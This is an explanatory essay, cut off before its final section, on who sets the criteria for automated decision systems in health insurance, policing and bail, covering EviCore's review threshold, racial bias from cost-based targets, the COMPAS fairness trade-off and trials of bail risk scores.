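# Who should set the rules for AI in healthcare, insurance and policing, and how people come to trust unelected technical authorities

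## How do AI systems come to govern healthcare, insurance and policing decisions?

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people, whether or not a person approves them. Health insurers use such systems to sort doctors' requests for treatment. Hospitals use them to read scans, and police forces use them to issue traffic fines, choose where to send patrols and match faces in camera footage. Some of the software learns from data, and some applies rules that a programmer wrote years ago.

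Every AI system used in healthcare, insurance or policing decisions applies criteria that somebody has to set. A rule-maker is anyone who sets them, whether in a statute, a regulation, a contract, a technical standard or code. Legislators write the most general criteria, but unelected officials, insurers, vendors and engineers often write the ones that decide a particular case.

### From a statute to a score

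American health insurance illustrates the whole process. It starts with the rules for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The Social Security Act, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer*, bars Medicare from paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. Insurers usually shorten this test to "medically necessary". Congress did not specify how the test applies to individual cases, such as whether a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath needs a catheter in his heart.

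The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issues coverage determinations, which state when Medicare pays for a given service. Private insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans, the commercial alternative to traditional Medicare, must follow them. When Medicare's criteria are incomplete, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* lets these insurers write "internal coverage criteria". An insurer must base these criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or sound clinical studies, and must publish them with its evidence and reasoning. If it adds criteria to interpret a general provision, it must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

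Insurers that use software remain bound by these limits. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) says that an algorithm may apply only the published criteria and may not change them over time. Insurers cannot end a patient's nursing care based only on a forecast of how long the patient will need it, and someone has to reassess the patient first.

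The next step is a contract. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get approval before a treatment or the insurer won't pay for it, and many hire another company to handle the requests. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and Capitol Forum reconstructed how this works at EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna, from internal documents and dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous. EviCore serves more than 100 insurers, including commercial companies and some Medicare and Medicaid contractors. Some pay it a flat rate, while others sign risk contracts. For example, if an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. A risk contract therefore gives EviCore a financial aim in addition to the medical criteria it applies.

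EviCore writes its own clinical guidelines, and its software scores each request. According to former employees, the score estimates the chance that the request will be approved. The model's target variable, meaning the quantity it predicts, is therefore approval rather than the patient's need.

A score affects a decision only once somebody chooses a threshold. At EviCore, requests that score below the threshold go to a person instead of receiving automatic approval, and five former employees said that the company can move it. If the threshold is 75%, the software approves a request that scores 80%. If the threshold is 95%, the same request goes to the company's nurses and doctors, who may find grounds to refuse it. The software cannot refuse requests, but sending more of them to review raises the chance of denials. Some insiders called the mechanism "the dial". Former employees said that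 EviCore raised the threshold when savings looked too small to prove the company's value to insurers, sometimes without the client's knowledge. It also lowered the threshold when doctors or employers complained about refusals.

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms only to approve appropriate care faster. EviCore said that it bases its decisions solely on its guidelines, which it does not interpret differently for different clients. That is compatible with the former employees' account, because the guidelines can stay the same while the number of requests that people check against them changes. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by the payment terms, and questioned whether a company that earns more by cutting claims could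 evaluate them objectively.

The reviewer at the end of this process has little time. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour. The patient sees only a letter. Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old warehouse maintenance worker in Ohio, got one saying that the catheter examination his doctor had requested for his heart was "not medically necessary". EviCore refused a second request, then approved a cheaper stress test. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after that test. Of four cardiology experts who reviewed the case for ProPublica, three considered the catheter examination appropriate and one would not have recommended it. If experts can disagree about one patient, the phrase "medically necessary" cannot settle the case alone, and much depends on the guideline.

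### How discretion moved from officials to designers

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an earlier version of this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They began with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees such as welfare workers and police officers who deal directly with citizens and have real discretion over what those citizens receive.

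Dutch officials once decided student grants case by case. They knew many of the applicants and considered their circumstances, but their judgments were not always admirable. They could give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, which the grants agency was becoming by the late 1990s, applicants enter their own data, the software decides, and an official looks at the case only if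 someone objects. The key employees are those who design and link the systems.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Under the new system cameras photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. Drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have some hope of a reduction, but the new law did not allow one.

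Bovens and Zouridis did not want officials to take decisions back from software. Software isn't influenced by seeing that an applicant came by car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But they were concerned that discretion had moved to the designers, who have to choose definitions, give vague terms an exact meaning and decide which databases to connect. In the student grants system, designers coded the rules on travel expenses according to an interpretation that an administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading can affect everyone to whom the rule applies, not just the people whose cases one official handles.

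By 2020, when Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens published *Automated Discretion*, the shift had gone further. Computers decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that Dutch citizens filed each year, and software selected the returns that a human official would see. Data analysts, who search records for patterns of risk, had also gained wide discretion. Ministers and senior managers still had formal authority and had to approve what the developers proposed. The paper cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation, which would mean that computers had concealed their discretion without removing it.

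This account fits some decisions in healthcare, insurance and policing better than others. The 2002 article dealt with agencies that process thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and left open whether nursing and ordinary police work would follow. Camera fines fit closely. An EviCore denial belongs at the screen level, because a doctor must still issue it. Stopping at that level may lead to errors, since the research that favoured full support from expert systems found most errors where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Patrol officers still use their own judgement on the street, but Zouridis and colleagues note that algorithms already determine where some forces send them.

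### Fixed rules, predictions and language models

The kind of software determines what its designer controls. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes of system by what each lets officials, citizens and auditors do. For most purposes, these can be grouped into fixed-rule software, predictive models and language-model tools.

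In fixed-rule software, people write the decision rules directly, such as allowing a test if the patient has a certain diagnosis. American states use it to check who qualifies for public benefits, including health coverage for people on low incomes. The Dutch speed-camera system is an example in policing. In insurance, *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a Cigna program that flags claims for procedures the company does not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees. Cigna told ProPublica that these reviews take place after treatment, so they deny payment rather than care.

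An expert can usually trace a fixed rule, though thousands of them together may be too complex for anyone to trace. Even a readable rule can produce unfair results. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a program that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which could shut out women on maternity leave.

A predictive model takes its rules from past cases. Hospitals use such models to interpret medical images, and police forces use them for facial recognition, which measures how closely two faces match. In insurance, UnitedHealth has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Healthcare Dive reported a Senate subcommittee's finding that the company's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, a period in which it used the tool. The timing alone does not prove that the tool caused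 the rise. Experts can inspect some predictive models directly, such as a regression with a modest number of weighted factors, but they mostly have to study a deep neural network by testing how it behaves.

Language-model tools start from a general model that an outside company trained on vast amounts of text. A hospital, insurer or police force then adapts it with instructions or further data. Such tools can draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation or a police report from body-camera audio, or summarise a claimant's file. None of these outputs is a decision, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss whatever it leaves out. The buyer also has little control over how the supplier built the model, and may rely on the supplier's general tests without testing the model on the task it will be used for. Rystrøm and colleagues point to New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly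 advised that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.

### Delegation, accountability, legitimacy and trust

Delegation means handing a decision, or the power to set its criteria, to another person, body or machine. In the Medicare example, Congress delegates to CMS, CMS leaves some criteria to insurers, and insurers may pass the work to a vendor. Each recipient gains some power over the outcome, and the question is whether anyone can hold that recipient accountable.

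Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from fines to a ruined reputation. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Public consultation is not enough either, because it gathers input before a policy is made and lacks justification, judgement and consequences.

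EviCore partly passes this test. Connecticut's Insurance Department reviewed 196 of its files, found more than 77 violations and fined it $16,000, a small sum for a company that handles requests for some 100 million people. EviCore also meets regularly with its clients and must show them savings to keep their contracts. A vendor can therefore be closely accountable to insurers but only weakly accountable to patients. An accountability gap exists when a system causes harm and no one can be made to explain it and bear the consequences.

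Power has normative legitimacy if it is justified, and perceived legitimacy if the people subject to it believe it is justified. It can have either one without the other. A patient may accept an insurer's refusal because the letter looks official, even though the insurer had no right to apply the criterion behind it. A driver may resent a camera fine that parliament properly authorised.

Trust is willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is deserving that reliance, so one can likewise exist without the other. A 2018 federal audit, which ProPublica obtained, found that EviCore had played a role in "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. Any of those patients who trusted the denial were relying on outdated guidelines.

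An unelected technical authority is a body or firm whose power over others rests on expertise rather than election. Examples include CMS, medicines regulators, standards bodies and software vendors. Their mandates differ a good deal. CMS acts under powers that Congress gave it, while EviCore acts under contracts with insurers.

### Who decides the case, and who sets the criteria

Arguments about AI in these fields often fail to distinguish who makes an individual decision from who sets the criteria for it, though the two can differ within a single system. No official judges an ordinary Dutch speeding case, but the fixed fine is based on public law. At EviCore, a doctor makes every final denial, but the company writes the guidelines and chooses how many requests its staff will examine.

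Human review, which requires a person to examine or approve an output before it takes effect, therefore deals mainly with individual decisions. Even if a law required a doctor's signature on every denial, EviCore could still move its threshold. In policing, an officer may decide whether to stop a man whom facial recognition software has flagged, but somebody else has already chosen how close a match must be before the software flags anyone, and so how many mistaken matches reach the officer.

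## Which policy choices do engineers make when they build these systems?

Building a predictive model means turning a broad aim, such as finding the patients who most need help, into settings a computer can use. Somebody has to choose what the model predicts, which past cases it learns from and which facts about a person it uses. They also have to set the threshold, decide how to distribute errors across groups, and settle what happens by default and when the model changes. Engineers make many of these choices as part of routine technical work. Each one affects who gets treatment, whose claim an insurer questions or whom a court considers dangerous.

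### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps to pick the patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to one of these products, including its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted.

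The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The software did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

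The cause was the target variable, a patient's medical costs in the following year. The software predicted these costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor, and discrimination or mistrust during care. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

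Predicting cost was defensible because the programmes exist partly to save money, insurers already have the cost data, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data and in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

| Target variable | Share of the highest-risk group who were Black | Share of all costs that the group accounted for |
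|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The model that predicted illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. Statistics can describe that trade-off, but whether a programme should favour the costliest patients or the sickest depends on what the programme is for.

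Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health among the same patients would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the one-hospital analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then changed only the model's prediction target, to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

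Regulators learned of the problem from the study. In October 2019 New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software as Impact Pro. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful in New York, "whether intentional or not". They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product. Meanwhile, Optum worked with the researchers on a correction. A better target was welcome, but a company and a few academics were deciding how much weight to give health relative to cost for patients across the country.

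Federal law has since moved the other way. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which the Department of Health and Human Services will no longer use disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to one group, regardless of intent. Software that excludes race and still underestimates Black patients' needs is a clear example, so the rule removes one of the more obvious federal objections to such software.

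*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes that, before using the software, the developer and the hospital should have checked together, under independent audit, what predicted cost measured and for whom. Comparing the scores with patients' medical records would have revealed the error.

Scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend have a similar problem. Nobody can observe every crime, so developers use re-arrest as the target. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) points out that re-arrest also depends on whom the police watch. If officers arrest Black people more often than White people for the same behaviour, a model will treat that difference as a difference in risk.

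### Which cases and which facts

A model generalises from the people in its training data. The Framingham score for heart disease performed well for White people of European descent and less well for groups missing from its data. Its European counterpart, SCORE2, divides the continent into four regions and adjusts its predictions to the average risk in each. A regional average can hide differences between groups, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch research in which SCORE2 performed worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. Its developers could have divided the population by income as well as by region, though they would have needed data on income to do so.

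The same question arose over COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that American courts and prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A study for California's prison department recommended rejecting it, partly because its formulas were based on people on probation in New York and it was unclear whether those formulas would work for Californian prisoners and parolees.

Developers also have to decide whether one model should cover everybody. Mulligan and Bamberger describe software that the US Department of Agriculture used to find fraud in food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor families buy groceries. In 2002 the department expelled several shops that served Muslim East African immigrants. The software had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars, but a reporter found ordinary explanations for both. Women without cars shopped together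 and bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. The software was based on the assumption that honest shoppers behave alike. Insurers that screen claims for fraud have to decide whether to assume the same about honest claimants.

Sometimes the assumption comes from another science. PredPol, which dozens of American police departments have used to predict where crimes will happen, adapted a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Crimes may cluster in a similar way, but police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed, whereas earthquakes can be detected without anyone reporting them.

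Engineers choose a model's features, the facts about each person that it uses. Leaving out race, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", often fails to make a model fair. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that other facts carry the same information. For example, the number of a person's previous offences partly reflects past policing. The care management software was biased even though it left out race.

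Including race in a clinical model can help Black patients, though people fear it will hurt them. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared two versions of a model of patients' disease risk. Family history was less reliable for Black patients because of differences in reporting, and the version without race underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the high-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. In other settings, adjusting for race could move Black patients into lower risk groups and cause them to lose access to screening. Whether to include race depends on the data and on how patients with high scores are treated, and the law may forbid it even where it improves accuracy. Mulligan and Bamberger make the same point about the use of sex in sentencing. Wisconsin seems to have left the decision whether to include sex to COMPAS's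 vendor, as the later Loomis case showed.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an insurer's software checks 10,000 treatment requests, of which 1,000 are for care the patient does not need. The insurer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary requests caught | 900 | 600 |
| Unnecessary requests missed | 100 | 400 |
| Necessary requests wrongly flagged | 900 | 180 |
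| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 77% |

Setting A catches 300 more unnecessary requests than setting B but wrongly flags 720 more necessary ones. If each missed unnecessary payment counts as 1 and each wrongful flag as *w*, the errors total 100 + 900*w* under A and 400 + 180*w* under B. A is better only if 720*w* is less than 300, so *w* must be less than about 0.42. If an unnecessary treatment costs $1,000 on average, the insurer should choose A only if it values the harm of a wrongful flag at less than about $417.

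To set *w*, somebody has to weigh patients' suffering against money. Research on how long patients wait and how many get worse would help, but more thorough software testing will not reveal the right value. The insurer pays for unnecessary treatment and may pass the cost on in premiums, while the patient bears the delay. An insurer that sets *w* at 0.1 will choose A, and a patient who sets it at 2 will choose B. A vendor that earns a share of the savings, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, has a financial reason to prefer the lower value. EviCore made this kind of choice when it set its "dial", whether or not anyone at the company wrote down a value for *w*.

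In criminal justice, the estimates vary widely. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites research in which missing a future offender counts from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. On the scale above, *w* therefore ranges from 0.38 to below 0.07.

The people who use a system may never notice that its threshold suits them badly. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but cause more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that doctors see alerts one patient at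 a time and cannot judge from them how a model performs across a population.

### Which errors should be equal?

Engineers choose the threshold that determines how many errors a system makes, and the fairness measure for judging how those errors are distributed across groups. The dispute over COMPAS showed that reasonable fairness measures can conflict.

In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Among those who reoffended, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and White defendants with that label reoffended.

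Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that four quantities are bound together in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk. Northpointe argued in its defence that PPV was equal across groups, while ProPublica objected that FPR and FNR were not.

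To see why the formula holds, take two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score correctly labels 65% of them, or 325, as high-risk. Because only 60% of high-risk labels are correct, there are about 542 such labels, of which 217 are wrong. Those 217 people are among the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The score correctly labels 195 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 130 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 19%.

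A score that treats groups equally by Northpointe's measure therefore treats them unequally by ProPublica's whenever their base rates differ, unless no one is wrongly labelled high risk. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Some critics objected that ProPublica's cutoff for high risk, a score of 4, was too low and that 7 would have been more suitable, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at 7 as well.

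An engineer can reduce the imbalance only by sacrificing another measure, and the formula doesn't determine which one. In the example, lowering the first group's false positive rate to 19% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 72% of its reoffenders, up from 35%. Alternatively, the engineer could let PPV differ, but a high-risk label would then mean different things for different groups.

Which error is worse depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a judge uses the score to set bail or a sentence, someone may lose their liberty because of a false positive, which is a strong reason to care about ProPublica's measure. In care management, a high score brings help, so the worse error is to miss a sick patient. The base rates are also open to question because they come from the same arrest records that make re-arrest a doubtful target. Part of the gap between the groups may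 therefore reflect policing. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

### Defaults and later updates

Buyers often keep a product's default settings. Amazon sold its face-matching software with a default threshold of 80%, although in its own guide it recommended 99% for many police uses. Defaults also determine what happens when a busy person does nothing. In the care management programme, a patient just below the cutoff for automatic selection could lose a place because a doctor was in a hurry.

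An update can change any of these choices or their effects. If a vendor retrains a model on newer cases, the scores may shift, and the same threshold will then flag different people. Mulligan and Bamberger stress that policymaking continues after the purchase if a system keeps learning while in use. Such changes are usually allowed, but the CMS rule against shifting coverage criteria is an exception.

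### Do engineers only carry out instructions?

Engineers could reply that they do not make policy, but build what a legislature or client asks for. This is often true of fixed-rule software. If a law sets the fine for each speed, the programmer has little to decide beyond how to implement it correctly, although the Dutch student grants system showed that even a written rule needs interpretation.

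The reply is weaker for predictive models, because the instructions usually don't cover the settings. A statute normally fixes the purpose and some limits on use. A standard such as "reasonable and necessary" doesn't specify whether the model should predict cost or illness, or how many wrongful flags are acceptable. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow risk scores in sentencing as long as the sentence stays within accepted guidelines, which restricts the judge but not the company that calculates the score. Anti-discrimination law may limit the use of race or sex as features, but it seldom names a fairness measure. Employment is a partial exception, and it shows that public bodies can set numerical standards when they choose to. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful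 group.

A hospital or police force could specify the target, the threshold and the acceptable error rates in its contract, rather than leave them to the engineers. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that government agencies usually don't specify these things, and often know little about how the system works. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programmes. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how anyone would measure success.

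Some records may be missing because of secrecy or poor filing rather than a failure to think. Vendors often claim their designs as trade secrets, and agencies have their own reasons to withhold documents. But an agency that cannot obtain the design of its own system could hardly have directed it.

Governments buy most of their AI. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Eslami and colleagues, 2024) quotes Senator Gary Peters, who said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts believe the share is higher in cities and states, which have fewer specialists. Some purchases receive less scrutiny than usual because they bypass conventional solicitation, in which an agency invites competing bids. *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, published by Tech Policy Press, discusses how local governments can review these proposals.

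Mulligan and Bamberger mainly argue that procurement has become a way of making policy without the safeguards that policy normally requires. When an American federal agency writes a binding rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from the duty to invite comments. Procurement law has safeguards, but they protect price and fair competition, among other things, and normally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. A police force that wrote "treat an 80% face match as a lead" into a public regulation might have to defend the number, but if it buys software with that setting, the number may never be discussed.

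Mulligan and Bamberger propose treating important design choices as policy. An agency would have to give reasons for them, draw on technical experts who work for government, and let the public see the political choices involved. They also want "contestable" systems, which show users the settings that carry value judgements and allow people to question them as the system changes. The fuller process would apply to choices that restrict an agency's later discretion or depend on value judgements, which would often include the choice of threshold and target variable. Agencies would not have to hold a consultation on each of the hundreds of small decisions in a model, which would be unworkable.

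A more serious limit is that their remedy applies only to government. Private insurers and hospitals, the main buyers of the care management product, have no duty to invite public comment when they buy software. Giving the choice to more experts may not be enough either. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's word "subpolitics" for decisions that data scientists, standards bodies and other specialists make among themselves, by methods that exclude most of the people affected. He accepts that the public need not guide every technical decision, but objects that specialists debate how to make a system fair or transparent and rarely ask whether anyone should use AI for the task at all.

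## Should such decisions be delegated to automated systems at all?

Any case for delegation depends on comparing the software with the people it would replace, since a system that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if those people make more. Coglianese and Lai stress in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human administration also has well-documented errors and biases, some of which have led to tragedies.

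### What software can do better

Fixed-rule software gives the same answer to the same facts, and so do most predictive models, but people often don't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city. The less skilled judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, even though that case had no bearing on the next defendant's risk.

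Software is also fast and cheap to run. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) cites an estimate that Estonia saves 2% of its GDP each year by automating many bureaucratic processes, though most of these are simple transactions such as filing taxes. In medicine, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software chose which scans needed a second reader. Screening with the software detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms (Hernström et al., 2025). Radiologists still decided which women to call back, so the hospitals delegated the sorting of scans but not the diagnosis.

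Finally, although a faulty rule applies everywhere at once, engineers can also inspect it and correct it everywhere at once. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take years. Obermeyer and colleagues tested a correction with the manufacturer of the care management software and removed most of the measured racial bias by changing what the model predicted.

### Would an algorithm make better bail decisions?

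After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Researchers have studied this decision closely because the law makes it depend largely on a prediction. In New York, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on part of the data to predict missed court dates from age, current charges and criminal record, and tested it on separate cases. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

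Testing the model was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They also ran a comparison that used only observed outcomes. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as a stricter judge, and then compared its results with that judge's.

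By their estimate, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. It could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time. These figures come from a simulation in which the model's ranking replaces the judge's. No court has to follow such a ranking, and judges may have aims that the data do not record, such as keeping a parent at home.

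### What happened when judges saw the scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months (reported in The Intercept, 2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson's study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also found that the total number of people released rose only slightly, while missed court dates and crime before trial increased.

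Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A separate local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only when the case number ended in an even digit, which made the choice of cases effectively random.

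The final results appeared in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Judges who saw the scores moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants whose judges saw the scores committed a new offence, against 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

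Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the tool separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to post it. Even a perfect prediction could not have helped the judge prevent misbehavior by the rest.

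Automatically following the tool's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial. Decisions by Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the tool, were also too harsh. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so its result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

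How much those unnecessary bail decisions matter depends on *w*, the weight given to a wrongful flag relative to a missed case. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges alone did better than the tool alone when *w* was at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or 0.35 for violent crime. Below those values the results were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any value they tested.

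In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial there with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who did not see the PSA required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. Whether that change was an improvement depends on values, because the decisions made with the tool look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail.

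Imai and colleagues also identify a problem with risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that behavior. Whatever the judge decides, some defendants would reoffend and others would not. Bail would keep some from committing a crime, and it may cause a few to commit one, for example if they lose a job while in jail. Two people with the same risk score can belong to different groups, so the researchers propose "triage scores" that account for what would happen under each decision.

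The Dane County analysis and the study by Angelova and colleagues measure different things, which may explain why their results seem hard to reconcile. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges in their city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides raised the rate of misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests which of the two ranks defendants by risk better. The Dane County analysis tested a different tool together with its recommended cutoff, and a tool that ranks people well can still cause harm if somebody sets its cutoff badly.

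Judges may also use scores for purposes that the designers did not intend. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges from four large American criminal courts, concludes that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. The evidence for using a good model to rank defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence that giving judges the scores will improve results.

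### Does the law allow it?

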